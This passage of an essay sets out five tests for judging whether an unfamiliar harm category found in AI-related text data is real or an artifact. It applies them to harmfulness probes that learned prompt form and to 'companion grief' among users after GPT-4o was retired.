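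This argument can excuse almost any mismatch if a company only has to say that its list had a different purpose. The company should also have to name the decision that each category serves. If two categories lead to the same penalties, reviewers and reporting duties, it can't defend the boundary between them on practical grounds. If a cluster would call for a response that no existing category triggers, the policy probably has a gap, even if it serves its original purpose well.

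### Testing a candidate category

A researcher who finds an unfamiliar category can use five tests to decide what it is. The cheaper ones come first:

1. **Repeat the analysis with other seeds, models and numbers of clusters.** The researcher should follow the texts and not the title, because a language model may give different clusters the same name. If 100 texts form a cluster in one run, the question is how many of them stay together in the next.
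2. **Control for length, source and style.** In one of the scenarios that Li and colleagues studied, the length of the response alone predicted the label on Llama with an AUROC of 0.995. In another, the test items contained numbers that happened to correlate with the labels, and the researchers had to fix the numbering in a later experiment. Prompt length may have shaped the clusters of pooled benchmark prompts too. A real category should survive among texts of similar length and within a single source.
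3. **Add harmless text on the same subject.** As with the banking questions suggested earlier for a fraud cluster, this shows whether the method has found a harm or only a topic. Matched pairs like Schwarz's make the comparison stricter, because they also keep the form of the request similar.
4. **Ask people who have not seen the cluster's name to judge the harm.** They should read texts from the cluster mixed with the harmless comparison texts, and say whether anyone was harmed and how badly. A title such as "predatory lending" would influence their answers. If they found harm in 40 of 50 texts from the cluster and 5 of 50 comparison texts, the category would look real. If the figures were 20 and 18, it would not.
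5. **Look for consequences.** A useful category should help to predict later incidents, or lead someone to make a different decision. The researcher should write down the prediction before seeing the new data.

No single test is enough. A flaw in a dataset will often reappear with every seed, so a stable category can be an artifact. A harm that people recognise immediately may be too rare to form a cluster in most runs. A category that fails the third test may still be a useful topic for a content moderator, as long as nobody treats the whole cluster as harmful.

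Here is how the tests apply to the category that Wang and colleagues' probes had learned, which looks like an artifact, and to companion grief, which looks like a gap:

| Test | The probes' "harmful" category | Companion grief |
|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | Similar failures in seven models | An earlier study found similar complaints; a rerun with another language model would help |
| **Length, source and style** | Fails, because a change of phrasing removes most false alarms | Uncertain, because most posts come from three subreddits |
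| **Harmless text on the same subject** | Fails on the harmless rewrites | Needs a comparison with ordinary complaints about updates |
| **Judgement without the name** | GPT-4o wrote the rewrites to be harmless, though people should confirm that they are | Needs readers who have not seen the word "grief" |
| **Consequences** | A filter would block innocent questions and miss most of HarmBench | Supports giving users notice before a model is retired |

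The probes' category is a fault of the method, even though it recurs when the experiment is repeated. Wang and colleagues got similar results with the first, middle and last layers of three models, and with other kinds of classifier on one of them. All of these probes made the same mistake because they learned from datasets in which harmful prompts had a recognisable form. Checking that a category recurs across seeds and models is therefore only a starting point. Clustering would probably have made the same mistake, because the harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites lay close together when the researchers plotted the activations in two dimensions.

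These probes had labels, so their category did not emerge as a cluster does. But a researcher who found the same grouping without labels and read only its harmful prompts could easily have named it "dangerous instructions", and that result would not justify changing a policy.

Companion grief has better support, mainly because it would change a decision. Members of a forum pick up one another's language, so the most useful next step would be to remove the three subreddits and check whether the category still appears. Readers who have not seen the category's name could then separate distress from irritation.

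OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice, so researchers could also test whether a taxonomy built from posts written before the second withdrawal, in February 2026, predicts which communities reported distress afterward and how severe it was. They could compare its predictions with ones based on MIT's existing category for overreliance. If the overreliance category predicted the distress equally well, companion grief might be a subcategory of it. If many of the distressed users had shown no sign of depending on the chatbot beforehand, the case for a separate category would be much stronger.
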